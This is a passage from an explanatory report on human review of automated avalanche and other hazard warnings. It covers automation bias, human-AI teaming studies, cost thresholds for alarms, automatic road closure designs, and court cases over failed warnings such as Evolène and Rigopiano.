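How many errors such checks catch depends partly on where the errors come from. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and an independent reviewer catches 60 of them. Now suppose half the errors come from data the reviewer also trusts, such as a snowfall forecast that is too low, and the reviewer can't detect any of those. With the same skill and attention, the reviewer still catches 60% of the other 50, so the number caught falls from 60 to 30 and the number missed rises from 40 to 70.

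| | Errors that get through if the reviewer can detect every type | Errors that get through if 50 come from shared data |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 100 | 100 |
| One reviewer who catches 60% of detectable errors | 40 | 70 |
| Two such reviewers, working independently | 16 | 58 |
| A perfect reviewer with the same data | 0 | 50 |

A second reviewer helps much less when both reviewers rely on the same data, and even a perfect one can't bring the figure below 50. Phoning an observer who has measured the snow could help more, because it might reveal errors that neither reviewer can see.

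Reviewers also change correct outputs. If the 100 errors came from 1,000 outputs, a reviewer who corrects 60 errors does more good than harm only if they spoil fewer than 60 of the 900 correct outputs, or 6.7%. With shared data, the limit falls to 30, or 3.3%. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they aren't in avalanche warning, but it shows why counting only the errors a reviewer catches overstates the benefit of review.

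Real cases are less clear-cut than the example, because people and models that share a source don't always make the same mistake. In mid-March 2021, the danger-level model and the forecasters both received the same low snowfall forecast, yet the bulletin for Davos still reached level 4.

Statistical methods that combine human and model predictions can fail to account for this problem. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes a method by Kerrigan and colleagues that assumes the two predictions are independent. If both rely on the same snowfall forecast, the method counts the same evidence twice, and the combined prediction is too confident.

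### Do people and AI do better together?

Experiments in other fields have tested this directly. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a duty forecaster does.

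The researchers measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that one average is about 2.3 points lower than the other.

The same team repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers.

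| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis: g (95% confidence interval) | 2026 analysis: g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

Both analyses found that people did better with AI than without it, but that on average the better of the two alone did better than the combination. The loss looks larger in 2026, but the intervals overlap too much for this to be good evidence of a decline. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the combinations, because the higher of two noisy scores is partly luck, and a service choosing its procedure in October can't know whether people or AI will do better in January.

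The average also combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI in the 2024 analysis, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. In classifying bird photographs, people reached 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

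This would be encouraging for SLF if its forecasters were better than the models, but nobody knows whether they are. The forecasters had a small lead in the published comparison, but they had access to the models when they wrote those forecasts. If the models alone are already better than the forecasters, or become so, the same review procedure could make forecasts worse.

In the 2026 analysis, results were better on both comparisons when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had tried this, and their average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Studies that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone. The analysis also excluded simple predictive models, so its findings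 may not apply to a random forest like the Swiss one.

### Weather forecasters with and without a model

The experiment by Flora and colleagues is closer to avalanche warning. It ran on weekdays from 2 May to 3 June 2022, during an annual US trial of new forecasting tools. The organisers randomly assigned participants to one of two groups, and most spent time in both during their week. Both groups had the same storm simulations, but one also had a machine-learning model that converted them into probabilities of tornadoes, large hail and damaging wind. Each group had two National Weather Service forecasters and four to six other participants, many of them researchers. Participants drew maps of the danger for two separate hours of the same afternoon.

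The forecasters who had the model scored 20–25% better for hail and wind and more than 50% better for tornadoes, though there were few tornadoes. The score combines the share of events detected with the share of warnings that proved right. On 3 May, the model highlighted northwest Ohio, where the simulations alone had shown only a weak signal. The group with the model included the area in its forecast, and severe wind was later reported there.

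These forecasters reported looking at more of the other forecast products than the control group did, perhaps to check model output that surprised them, so they don't seem to have simply copied the model. The extra reading may also explain part of their better performance.

But the experiment compared assisted forecasters with unassisted ones, so it can't show whether the assisted forecasters did better than the model alone. Participants used the model for two or three days at most, too short for their skills or vigilance to fade. The control group could have looked at the model and was simply trusted not to. People who volunteer for such trials are also probably keener on new tools than most forecasters. Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024), in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML*, wrote that the field lacked empirical evidence about the Weather Service's forecasters,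 who are among the main intended users.

### Why reviewers stop checking

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. She wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Taking over also requires skills that fade without practice.

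Rare errors make careful review hard to sustain, even though a forecaster doesn't stare at one display all day. Suppose a reviewer checks two forecasts a day through a 150-day winter, and 1% of them contain a serious error. That is three forecasts out of 300. Approving the other 297 without checking would have done no harm, so experience gives the reviewer little reason to keep checking carefully.

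*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit software, summarises earlier research on two kinds of error that automation bias causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by lowering the danger level to 2 because the model proposes it. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem that the machine didn't flag. Omission would be the main risk if a service called in a forecaster only on days that a model marked as unusual.

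In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of experiments and found that experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals, relied too heavily on automation. People checked it less when other tasks competed for their attention, as is normal during a storm. Telling people to be careful did not prevent automation bias.

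Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could also lead them to reject more correct advice, because people can rely too much and too little on the same system. In one of the question-answering tasks in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), over-reliance (following wrong advice) was 35% to 37%, and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) was 41% to 42%. Both errors were common, but the participants weren't doing hazard work, so the exact rates may not apply to it.

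In avalanche safety, most of the direct evidence concerns skiers rather than forecasters. *From Human Factors to Human-Technology Factors* (Hartmann and Smith, 2026) describes a 2019 accident in Colorado in which a group used a digital map to choose a descent that appeared to be less steep than 30 degrees. The slope actually measured 32 to 34 degrees. The example fits automation bias, though the paper describes many of its links between technology and bad decisions as suggestive rather than proven.

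The combined value from which SLF's forecasters start their discussion may also bias their judgment. Techel told Hartl that the aim is to stop a strong personality from pushing a proposal through, and called the starting value a "statistically relatively strong anchor". Such an anchor helps when the value is right, but it makes an error harder to correct. Nobody has published figures on how often SLF's forecasters stay with a wrong starting value.

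### What happens when forecasters stop forecasting

Loss of skill is still mainly a future risk in Switzerland. Techel said he works through the same considerations as he did a few years ago and uses the models as a second opinion, so he still practises the task. Hartmann and Smith list skill erosion among the possible effects of technology on skiers, but they don't measure it.

The risk would grow if forecasters only approved model output. SLF managed without the danger-level model during a two-month outage because its staff were still forecasting. A team that had only approved output for ten years might find such an outage much harder, particularly if most of its members had joined during that time.

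The models' training data include danger levels that people assigned and later checked. If forecasters adopt a model's answers, these data will also get worse, because the next model will be trained partly on the previous model's output. Agreement between people and models will then be even weaker evidence that either is right. A service that wants to know whether review works has to keep some human forecasts that no model has influenced.

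### Forming a judgement first

*Trusting the Tool* summarises research showing that asking people to decide before they see a machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance. SLF's forecasters did this as a group in 2021/22. Today they do it only in their individual drafts, which they prepare using information from the other models. A draft can therefore be independent of the other forecaster's view but still be influenced by the models.

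The software could save the forecaster's first judgement before displaying any model output. This would take some time, which a service has when preparing a daily bulletin but not when an avalanche is already moving. Researchers could also use the saved judgements to check whether forecasters' changes made the forecast better or worse. Judging first doesn't prevent errors that come from data the forecaster and the model share, because a forecaster who trusts a wrong snowfall forecast will make the same error before seeing the model output as after.

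### Flagging disagreement

Techel already looks again when the model's level differs from his, because either he has overlooked something or the model lacks information. Software could highlight these cases so that forecasters spend their time on them.

It could also flag days when the model's trees are divided, but this signal is fairly weak. In the first live winter, when the model matched the bulletin on north-facing slopes, it gave the correct level an average probability of 69% at level 1 but only 55% at level 2. When it differed from the bulletin, its average probability for any level was below 60%. A warning triggered by probabilities below 60% would therefore flag many level 2 forecasts that matched the bulletin.

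Comparing inputs may be more useful than comparing the forecaster's conclusion with the model's, because the two conclusions agree when they share an error. In March 2021, a simple program without any avalanche modelling could have flagged the gap between the forecast snowfall and the larger total that included station measurements.

### Practising with planted errors

A service could give forecasters data from a past day with a deliberate error added, such as a snowfall total that is a third too low, and see whether they notice. These exercises should run in a separate copy of the software so that no planted error can reach the public. They would give forecasters some of the practice they miss because real errors are rare. They would also measure the catch rate, which was assumed to be 60% in the example above, and show which types of error reviewers miss.

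Some laboratory evidence supports this. In one experiment that Parasuraman and Manzey review, participants who had seen an automated aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, although this didn't remove the problem. Forecasters who know they are in an exercise will probably look harder than usual, so the catch rate measured there may be higher than in routine work.

### What SHAP values explain

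An explanation might help a reviewer decide whether to trust a prediction. Pérez-Guillén and colleagues applied SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) to the Swiss danger-level model. SHAP takes the difference between the model's average output and today's prediction and divides it among the inputs.

In an invented example, a model gives level 4 a probability of 10% on average and 40% today. The probability would be 30% based on today's new snow alone and 15% based on today's wind alone. If snow is considered first, it adds 20 percentage points and wind adds the remaining 10. If wind is considered first, it adds 5 and snow adds 25. SHAP averages each factor's contribution across the two orders, which gives 22.5 points for snow and 7.5 for wind, adding up to the 30-point difference.

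New snow over three and seven days and how far a skier sinks into the snow were among the five most important inputs at every danger level. At the Weissfluhjoch station in March 2021, more than about 17 centimetres of new snow in a day, or 30 in three days, pushed the prediction towards level 4.

SHAP also helped to locate a weakness in the model. Forecasters kept the danger at level 3 from 23 to 26 March because of a persistent weak layer, while the model's expected danger value fell from 2.3 to 2.0. In the simulation, a crack could still spread easily through a weak layer late that month, but the SHAP values showed that the measure of crack spread had too little influence to keep the prediction high. A forecaster who saw this would have a specific reason to question the lower value.

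Some SHAP values are much harder to use. Low values of one stability index, which indicate unstable snow, pushed the model towards levels 2 and 4, while high values pushed it towards levels 1 and 3. This pattern describes how the model calculates but makes little sense as a description of snow. SHAP values also don't show whether an input is correct. If the snowfall figure is too low, they will correctly attribute the low prediction to a lack of new snow.

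Pérez-Guillén and colleagues suggest using SHAP for daily forecasting, training new forecasters and finding unusual inputs. They showed what drove the model's predictions, but did not test whether forecasters who see SHAP values make better decisions.

Research on other explanations gives mixed results. They had no significant effect in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 one they were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance but can reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the whole task. By that reasoning, SHAP should help more with a snowfall total, which a forecaster can check against a station's measurement, than with a simulated weak layer, which someone may have to dig a pit to check.

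The US forecasters also had an explanation tool. Clicking on a storm displayed five important inputs and how they compared with those of past severe storms. Some forecasters said the tool helped them understand the model, some found it too much information, and many barely used it. Everyone in the group with the model also had access to the explanations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the model.

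A direct test would give two groups of forecasters data from the same past days and the same model output, with SHAP values for only one group. Some days would include a wrong input, and others would include a correct but surprising prediction. Researchers could then count how many errors each group caught and how many correct predictions it wrongly changed.

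## When is it worth waiting for a human decision, and how can the decision be divided?

A reviewer who stops most false alarms can still make a warning system worse by taking too long or blocking too many real alarms. Whether review is worthwhile depends on how often the alarms are real, how well the reviewer tells real alarms from false ones, how much protection the delay removes, and how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. The comparison between false alarms and misses comes first because it also determines when to warn at all.

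### How likely must an event be?

Call the probability of the event p, the cost of a false alarm F and the cost of a miss M. As with a person deciding whether to respond to a doubtful alarm, a warning is worthwhile when silence would cost more on average:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

*Decision criteria for Earthquake Early Warning applications* (Wu, Beck and Heaton, 2012) credits this rule to earlier work by Grasso, Beck and Manfredi. In the 2012 version, M covers only the loss that a warning could still prevent. If an alert would reach a town after the shaking has passed, M is zero and the threshold is 100%, so the alert isn't worth sending however certain the earthquake is.

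In their interview study, Sättele and colleagues gave illustrative costs for avalanche decisions. A miss costs 1,000, and a false alarm costs 10 for an expert who tolerates risk or 5 for one who avoids it. With these costs, the first expert should close a road when the chance of an avalanche exceeds about 1% (10/1,010), and the second when it exceeds about 0.5% (5/1,005). Both should therefore close the road at a 2% chance.

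These best guesses are not very consistent with each other. In the same model, the chance of an avalanche is 20% even when the danger is low. That is far above either threshold, so an expert who followed the model perfectly would warn in every situation. Not warning at low danger would be justified only if the loss from a false alarm were at least 250, a quarter of the loss from a miss.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer from past decisions how much worse a miss was considered than a false alarm. If a commune usually closes its road once it puts the chance of an avalanche at 5%, it is implicitly treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Rheinberger's *Learning from the past* uses signal detection theory, which rests on the same trade-off, to evaluate past road closures by two Swiss avalanche services.

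### Who chooses the costs?

F and M are value judgements, and they can be uncomfortable to make. Wu and colleagues, for example, considered an evacuation alarm for an imaginary four-storey building in Los Angeles. They assumed that a collapse would kill 20 people and a partial collapse 2, and that evacuation would prevent 40% of the deaths in a collapse and 80% in a partial collapse. To weigh the lives saved against lost business, they valued the downtime from each evacuation at 0.2 of a life, so five evacuations count as much as one death. On these assumptions, the alarm should sound once the chance of collapse exceeds 0.6%, but another engineer could defend a different figure.

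A single alert can also call for several thresholds. *Earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms but it's still worth it* (2019) contrasts people, who lose very little by taking cover, with a nuclear power plant, where an emergency shutdown for a false alarm is expensive. *Expected loss-based alarm threshold set for earthquake Early Warning systems* (Iervolino, Giorgio and Manfredi, 2007) sets a threshold for a classroom where pupils shelter under their desks and a false alarm interrupts a lesson. In Science News' *False alarms may be a necessary part of earthquake early warnings*, USGS seismologist Sarah Minson described the choice as a matter of "relative risk appetite".

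Whoever automates a warning has to set these costs in advance, whereas an official who approves each warning can leave them unstated and weigh them differently from day to day. *Quantitative Protocols for Decision-Making in Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Woo, 2017) proposes protocols based on the ratio between the loss an action would prevent and the cost of the action. For the earlier avalanche with a 2% chance of reaching the hospital road, a protocol based on the threshold above would close the road if M is 1,000 and F is 10. If F is 30, the threshold rises to 2.9% and the road would stay open.

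### When does review pay?

Now suppose that a radar or a model has already triggered. Let q be the chance that the trigger is real and r the share of false triggers that the reviewer stops. Let x be the share of protection that review loses on real triggers, through delay and wrong rejections. For each trigger, review saves (1 − q) × r × F on average and costs q × x × M. It pays if

(1 − q) × r × F > q × x × M

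*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a related criterion for choosing between a person and a machine, based on each one's rate of misses and false alarms, how serious those errors are, and how common real failures are. The inequality here describes a person who checks the machine's alarms instead of replacing the machine.

In this invented example, half the triggers are real, the reviewer stops 90% of the false ones, and a miss costs 1,000. If a false alarm costs 10, review is worthwhile only if x, the share of real triggers missed because of review, is below 0.9%. If a false alarm costs 200, the limit rises to 18%. The table shows how the limit changes when the detector gets better or worse.

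| Share of triggers that are real (q) | Limit on x if a false alarm costs 10 | Limit on x if a false alarm costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.1% | None: without review, the warning isn't worth sending |
| 50% | 0.9% | 18% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 2% |

A reviewer who wrongly rejects one real trigger in a hundred already exceeds the 0.9% limit, even if the check takes no time. Stricter reviewers tend to reject more real triggers along with more false ones, so stricter review doesn't solve this. As the detector improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to catch but delays just as many real warnings.

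The value of q depends partly on what counts as real. Humstad (2024), who works at the Norwegian road authority, reports that the authority found weather often caused more than 50% of radar detections, which is close to the invented 50%. On a road in Ticino, almost every detection was an avalanche, but only 18 of 186 closures involved one that came near the road. If "real" means dangerous to traffic, q there is about 10%. Forecasts for a single avalanche path can also have a low q. Schweizer (2009) expects a high share of false alarms when the critical depth of new snow occurs every year or two.

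The same inequality applies to waiting for more sensor data, which makes a warning more reliable but leaves less time to act on it. *Seismic Early Warning Systems* investigates this trade-off. Wu and colleagues suggest waiting for an update if that would still leave enough time to complete the protective action.

### A road light and a village evacuation

F is very low for a road light, because a false alarm usually delays drivers by only a few minutes. *Improved Winter Safety for the Olivone-Campo Blenio-Cozzera Road in Southern Switzerland* (Wahlen, Soldati and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 3 minutes for closures on the Ticino road that ended automatically. If the harm from such a closure is set at 1 and the harm from a miss at 1,000, then even if only 10% of triggers are real, review is worthwhile only while x stays below about 0.8%.

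It would be hard for a person to approve every closure in time, and even one late approval in a hundred would be too many. Geopraevent's *Avalanche detection with automatic closure and reopening of road and rail* describes an avalanche on 5 February 2019 that followed a glacier collapse. The powder cloud reached the railway tracks 2 minutes and 17 seconds after the automatic closure. A reviewer who took one minute to open the webcam and decide would have used 44% of that time, though some vehicles might still have stopped.

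An evacuation costs far more. A miss may also cost far more when a whole village is at risk, so a higher F doesn't justify review by itself; its ratio to M matters. The stronger reason for review is the time available. In their Preonzo analysis, Sättele and colleagues chose a lead time of one day, which was long enough to clear the factories and put protective measures in place. An hour's meeting takes about 4% of that day and probably reduces the protection by much less than 4%.

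Wrong rejections are the larger danger. The more risk-tolerant rule in the Preonzo simulation lost 15% to 35% of the protection. If half the triggers are real and F has the invented value of 200, only the smallest of those losses would stay within the 18% limit.

### Dividing the decision

A service can choose arrangements between full approval and no review. They differ in what happens when the person is slow or absent.

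| Design | Hazard it suits | Typical failure | Real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves before release | A costly response, with far more lead time than the check needs | Nobody answers, or approval comes too late | Tsunami sirens in Fiji; mudflow warnings at Mount Rainier |
| Automatic release, which a person can cancel | Seconds or minutes of lead time and a cheap response | People have reacted before the cancellation | Avalanche radar at Zermatt |
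| Automatic release if nobody responds in time | Enough time for a short check, but reviewers who may be hard to reach | A false alarm goes out while the reviewer sleeps | In part, Geopraevent's alerting service |
| A machine may raise a warning, but only a person may lower it | Danger that can persist after the measurements calm down | The warning stays in place too long | Norway's early geophone systems |
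| Automatic local measures, with human decisions on wider ones | A fast local hazard within a slower regional one | Staff are out of practice when the automatic part fails | The Olivone road in Ticino |

A government officer told The Fiji Times that Fiji's tsunami sirens are not automatic. Staff verify the event, analyse the threat and consult the disaster management office before they press a button that triggers 13 sirens. This can work when the earthquake is distant, but a wave from a nearby earthquake could arrive during the consultation.

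Mount Rainier in Washington State can produce lahars, or volcanic mudflows. According to USGS, computers analyse the sensor signals continuously and alert two emergency centres, whose staff then start the public warning. Slides by USGS (2023) give about 20 minutes for the town of Ashford and 60 for Orting. A five-minute check would take a quarter of Ashford's time but a twelfth of Orting's, so the same procedure could suit one town and not the other. Both centres are staffed 24 hours a day, unlike the local end of Kerr County's warning chain, and they must train for and test their written procedures.

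With automatic release and the option to cancel, a person checks the alarm after the road has closed. *Real-Time Avalanche Detection with Long-Range, Wide-Angle Radars for Road Safety in Zermatt* describes the Zermatt system (2016), in which local authorities receive a message, look at three webcams and can reset the lights and barriers from a phone. From December 2015 to April 2016, the radar detected 27 avalanches and gave no false alarms. Requiring approval before release would have prevented no false alarms that winter, although it might have avoided some closures for avalanches that stopped short of the road.

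A timer limits the damage when nobody answers. If the reviewer misses one call in five and every warning needs approval, a fifth of the real warnings never go out, so x is at least 20%, above the 18% limit for a false alarm that costs 200. If the system instead releases the warning by itself after ten minutes, false triggers also go out when the reviewer misses the call, so r falls from 90% to 72% and the limit on x falls to 14.4%. But a missed call then delays a real warning by only ten minutes, which may be a small share of an hour's lead time.

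Complete versions of this design are hard to find in public warning systems. Geopraevent's alerting service comes close, since a message that nobody confirms can eventually set off the community sirens. A timer may weaken review over time, because a reviewer who does nothing gets the same result as one who approves.

Norway's early avalanche detection systems for roads could close a road automatically but not reopen it. From 1981, geophones at Lauvjuvet turned on traffic signals when ground vibrations crossed a threshold. They couldn't detect whether the avalanche had reached the road, so a contractor had to drive out, look and reset the system by hand. Humstad writes that roads could stay closed for several hours with no avalanche on them.

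For danger levels, however, the same one-way rule would make the average level drift upwards, because the service would always publish the higher of two opinions. In the Swiss model's first live winter, the rule would have let the model raise the published level on north-facing slopes in about a tenth of cases, but not lower it in the fifth of cases where the model was below the bulletin, although in February 2021 it would have kept the model from lowering the warning before the forecasters did.

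At Olivone, three traffic lights close the road automatically, while the avalanche commission uses the radar's records to assess the wider situation. A hard disc fault disabled the radar from 7 to 14 March 2024, just after a period of frequent avalanches. During such an outage, people have to make the decisions about the road. The two previous winters had brought little snow, so staff had had little practice. Wahlen and colleagues, a team from the supplier and the canton, recommend training staff to interpret the data. In Norway, some infrasound sensors, which pick up very low-frequency sound, are used only to alert forecasters and road operators to ongoing avalanche activity, and those people decide whether to close the road.

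### When can the road reopen?

Every closure also requires a decision about when to reopen. There is usually more time for this decision than for the decision to close, but reopening too early puts people back under a slope that is still dangerous.

Delay before an alarm reduces protection. Delay before reopening keeps people safe and costs only time, so human review is easier to justify. Let s be the chance that the road is still dangerous when the machine would reopen it, c the share of those cases that a person would catch, and D the cost of keeping the road closed during the check. The check pays if

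s × c × M > D

With invented values of 1,000 for M, 80% for c and 2 for D, it pays once s exceeds 0.25%.

Norwegian road authorities now treat alarms differently depending on how far the avalanche travelled. If it enters a danger zone close to the road, the road stays closed until someone has inspected it. If it stops above that zone, the system reopens the road automatically after a few minutes. Holmbuktura was the first site to use this approach, in 2019. Previously, Humstad reports, a small avalanche that stopped some 200 metres away could close a road for more than two hours, even in good visibility. He attributes this to uncertainty and overcommitment among the people involved.

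At Bogelia, the system has also checked its own detections since 2023. A cloud of snow or rain moving towards the radar can look like an avalanche, but it may last too long, float too high above the ground or spread sideways in a way an avalanche wouldn't. When the software recognises one of these patterns, it reopens the road after one to five minutes, compared with 15 to 60 for a manual evaluation. The road still closes first, so the check doesn't delay the alarm. Humstad gives no figures for roads that a system reopened wrongly, and without them nobody can estimate s.

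Human checks caused much of the closure time at Olivone. The system reopens the road two minutes after the last detected movement unless the avalanche has come close to the road. Over three winters, 168 closures ended automatically and 18 needed a person. In one eight-day period the road was closed for six hours, mostly because of two night closures of more than two hours each. The people responsible can inspect the road by camera, but only 13% of the avalanches were clearly visible when the radar detected them. Two-thirds happened in darkness or poor visibility. If a reviewer can't see the slope, c is low and the check may do little except delay reopening.

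Waiting for daylight can raise c. The radar company Geoprevent (2020) describes a rockfall that closed a road at 10:04 pm on 5 May 2020. Fifty seconds later, rocks hit several protective barriers. The road stayed shut until a geologist had inspected the site in daylight and staff had reactivated the triggered sensors, and it reopened within a day. The extra hours of closure may also disrupt fewer people at night, when there is little traffic.

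After an avalanche stops above the road, more snow may remain on the slope and could still slide. At Olivone, 16 of the 214 detections involved several avalanches at once. Automatic reopening is defensible because the radar continues to monitor the slope and can close the road again. It would therefore make sense to keep the road closed whenever the radar reports a fault, until a person has assessed the slope.

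Officials can't rely on clearing a village again in two minutes, so before residents return, they need to know whether a renewed acceleration of the slope would leave enough time for another evacuation, including at night. At Preonzo, the rock accelerated again after people had returned, but there were still almost three days to clear the factories a second time. Returning would have been much more dangerous on a slope that can fail within an hour of speeding up, even if the rock had been moving just as slowly when people went back.

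## Who has been held responsible when warnings failed?

The rockfall at Preonzo hurt nobody, so no criminal court had to decide whether the crisis team had been careless in letting people return to work. In cases elsewhere, people died, and judges spent years reviewing decisions that officials had made within hours.

The same failure can have criminal, civil and disciplinary consequences. A criminal court decides whether a particular person committed an offence, such as causing death by negligence. Civil liability concerns who must compensate the victims, which can be the official's employer. The employer decides on disciplinary action, as when Hawaii's emergency agency dismissed the employee who sent the false missile alert in 2018. In Italy, victims can claim damages within the criminal trial, so one judgment may cover both punishment and compensation.

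### What does a court ask?

The Swiss Federal Court set out the test for criminal liability in its 2006 judgment on the security chief of Evolène, which the legal database Omnilex reproduces. Under the first part of the test, failing to prevent a death is a crime only if the person had a special legal duty to prevent it, which the court calls the position of a guarantor. The duty can come from a law, a contract or the circumstances, for instance when the person created the danger.

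The court then asks whether the person could have foreseen events, at least in broad outline, given their own knowledge and abilities at the time. An experienced mountain guide may therefore have to foresee more than a newly elected mayor. The court must also find that the person failed to make the effort that could be expected of them.

Finally, the missing measure must have been able to prevent the deaths. If a car was already under the slope when an official should have closed the road, closing it might not have saved the driver.

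These questions apply to individuals, but an organisation may also have to pay damages for what its officials did or for failing to supervise them.

### Evolène: the right danger level, but too few measures

On the evening of 21 February 1999, after weeks of heavy snowfall, avalanches above Evolène in Valais killed 12 people. Five were in a chalet, four were on or beside the main valley road, and three were out walking.

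SLF's bulletin that afternoon put the danger in the area at level 4. The commune's security chief, a well-known mountain guide who had done the job for about 25 years, judged it to be level 5. *Der Lawinenniedergang in Evolène vom 21. Februar 1999* (Schweizer and Seiler, 2007) reports that the court's experts later concluded he was right. He had closed two roads and checked that the most exposed chalet was empty. But he didn't evacuate the chalet where the five people died or propose closing the main road, because he expected the damp, compact snow lower down to slow any avalanche.

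The commune had a hazard map with red zones for frequent and severe avalanches, blue zones for rare and weak ones, and white zones for ground considered safe. The chalet was in a blue zone, and the main road crossed the red zone four times. The Federal Court held that anyone who recognised level 5 had to expect avalanches in both zones, and that the security chief should have consulted the map instead of relying on his experience. The avalanche also reached a white zone, where nobody could have foreseen it. This didn't clear him, because the court blamed him only for failing to protect the red and blue zones.

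He also argued that closing the main road wasn't his decision. His contract with the canton reserved it for the district road inspector. The court rejected the argument because, in practice, the inspector relied on his information and proposals. An adviser can therefore be criminally responsible for a decision that formally belongs to somebody else.

The commune president's case raised the opposite question of how far a person in charge can rely on an expert. He was a cook by training and had no expertise in avalanches. Omnilex's *Negligent homicide by omission and expert evidence in avalanche case* (2006) contains the judgment on his appeal. The court started from the principle of trust, which Swiss courts developed for road traffic. Under this principle, drivers may assume that others will take reasonable care unless something suggests otherwise. A superior can rely on a subordinate in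 a similar way, but only if the superior has chosen a qualified person, instructed them properly and supervised them.

The president could trust the guide's assessment of the danger. But he knew that the situation was extreme, so he also had to check that the measures matched it. The map would have shown him that the chalet was in a danger zone and that the guide's plan was inconsistent, because it protected homes in the red zone but left the road through the same zone open.

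The Federal Court upheld both convictions on 30 August 2006. The security chief received a suspended two-month sentence for nine of the deaths, and the president received a suspended one-month sentence for the five in the chalet. The fault was mainly in the decision, but the courts also criticised the commune's preparation. For example, its avalanche service had no written job description.

Schweizer and Seiler accept the judgments as clear and consistent but criticise the expert evidence behind them. The experts cited 98 centimetres of new snow in three days at a nearby station, but that figure was measured the morning after the avalanche. The total on the morning before it was 67 centimetres. The experts also wrongly treated a table of snowfall totals as a definition of the danger levels. Schweizer and Seiler therefore doubt that anyone could have identified level 5 objectively that afternoon.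 They also reject the claim that level 5 always requires evacuating the blue zone, because people inside reinforced buildings there should be safe, though this chalet had no reinforcement. The study came from SLF, whose bulletin the experts had called wrong, so it isn't a neutral source, but its dates for the snow measurements are easier to check than its view of what was foreseeable.

The security chief's better assessment of the danger became evidence against him. The experts said that an avalanche was foreseeable all the way down to the valley floor only at level 5, so the case against him might have been weaker if he had simply accepted the bulletin's level 4. He could still have been convicted, because the previous day's bulletin had reported avalanches in places they rarely or never reached.

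### Rigopiano: the map that nobody made

On 18 January 2017 an avalanche of about 120,000 tonnes destroyed the Hotel Rigopiano in Farindola, in Italy's Abruzzo region. It killed 29 people, and 11 survived, according to Cottone's *Nine years after the Rigopiano tragedy*.

At Evolène the officials had a map and failed to use it. In Abruzzo, a central accusation was that regional officials had never produced an avalanche map. The courts disagreed for years about whether this was a crime:

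| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| First trial, Pescara | The judge acquitted 25 of 30 defendants |
| First appeal, February 2024 | The court convicted eight people |
| Court of Cassation, December 2024 | Italy's highest criminal court made some convictions final and ordered a new appeal for ten defendants |
| Second appeal, Perugia, 11 February 2026 | The court convicted three regional officials, acquitted five defendants and found two cases time-barred |

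AgroToday reported the first verdict, and ANSA's *Cassation's Rigopiano sentence postponed to Dec. 3* (2024) reported the second. LaPresse's *Rigopiano, second appeal in Perugia set for 10 October* (2025) gives the number of defendants sent back for a new appeal.

One of the final convictions is of the former prefect of Pescara, who represented the national government in the province. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Rigopiano, one year and eight months sentence for former prefect Provolo finalised* reports that his offences were forgery and refusing to perform official acts. His case therefore concerned official conduct rather than the missing map.

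The appeal court in Perugia sentenced the three regional officials to two years each for culpable disaster, which means negligently causing a disaster. Two earlier courts had acquitted them. LaPresse's *Rigopiano, in Perugia appeal court 3 convictions and 5 acquittals* (2026) lists Farindola's former mayor among those acquitted. L'Indipendente's *Disastro di Rigopiano* (2026) reports that the three officials must also compensate 77 relatives of the victims for the harm caused by the missing map, and that more than 30 million euros in total is at stake in the relatives' civil cases.

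No later verdict appears to have been reported by early October 2026. A second-appeal judgment like this one can still go back to the Court of Cassation, so the convictions may not be final.

The case extends responsibility much further back in time than Evolène did. *La responsabilità penale dei pubblici amministratori per eventi fortuiti naturali* (Stea, 2026) analyses the case by distinguishing "distal" from "proximal" prevention, roughly what officials do long before an event and what they do as it approaches. A missing map is a distal failure that neither a forecaster on duty that afternoon nor a better model of the day's danger level could have repaired.

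### L'Aquila: the science and the reassurance

On 31 March 2009, a national expert commission met in L'Aquila, central Italy, where a series of small tremors had been worrying residents. Six days later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people. In October 2012, a court convicted six scientists and engineers, along with Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the Civil Protection Department, of manslaughter and sentenced each of them to six years in prison.

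According to Science Chronicle (2016), the judge blamed the experts for failing to analyse the risk properly, and in particular for ignoring a 1995 paper that predicted a major earthquake there by 2015. He rejected the common description of the case as a conviction for failing to predict an earthquake. In his view, the experts could have given a proper account of the risk without knowing the date.

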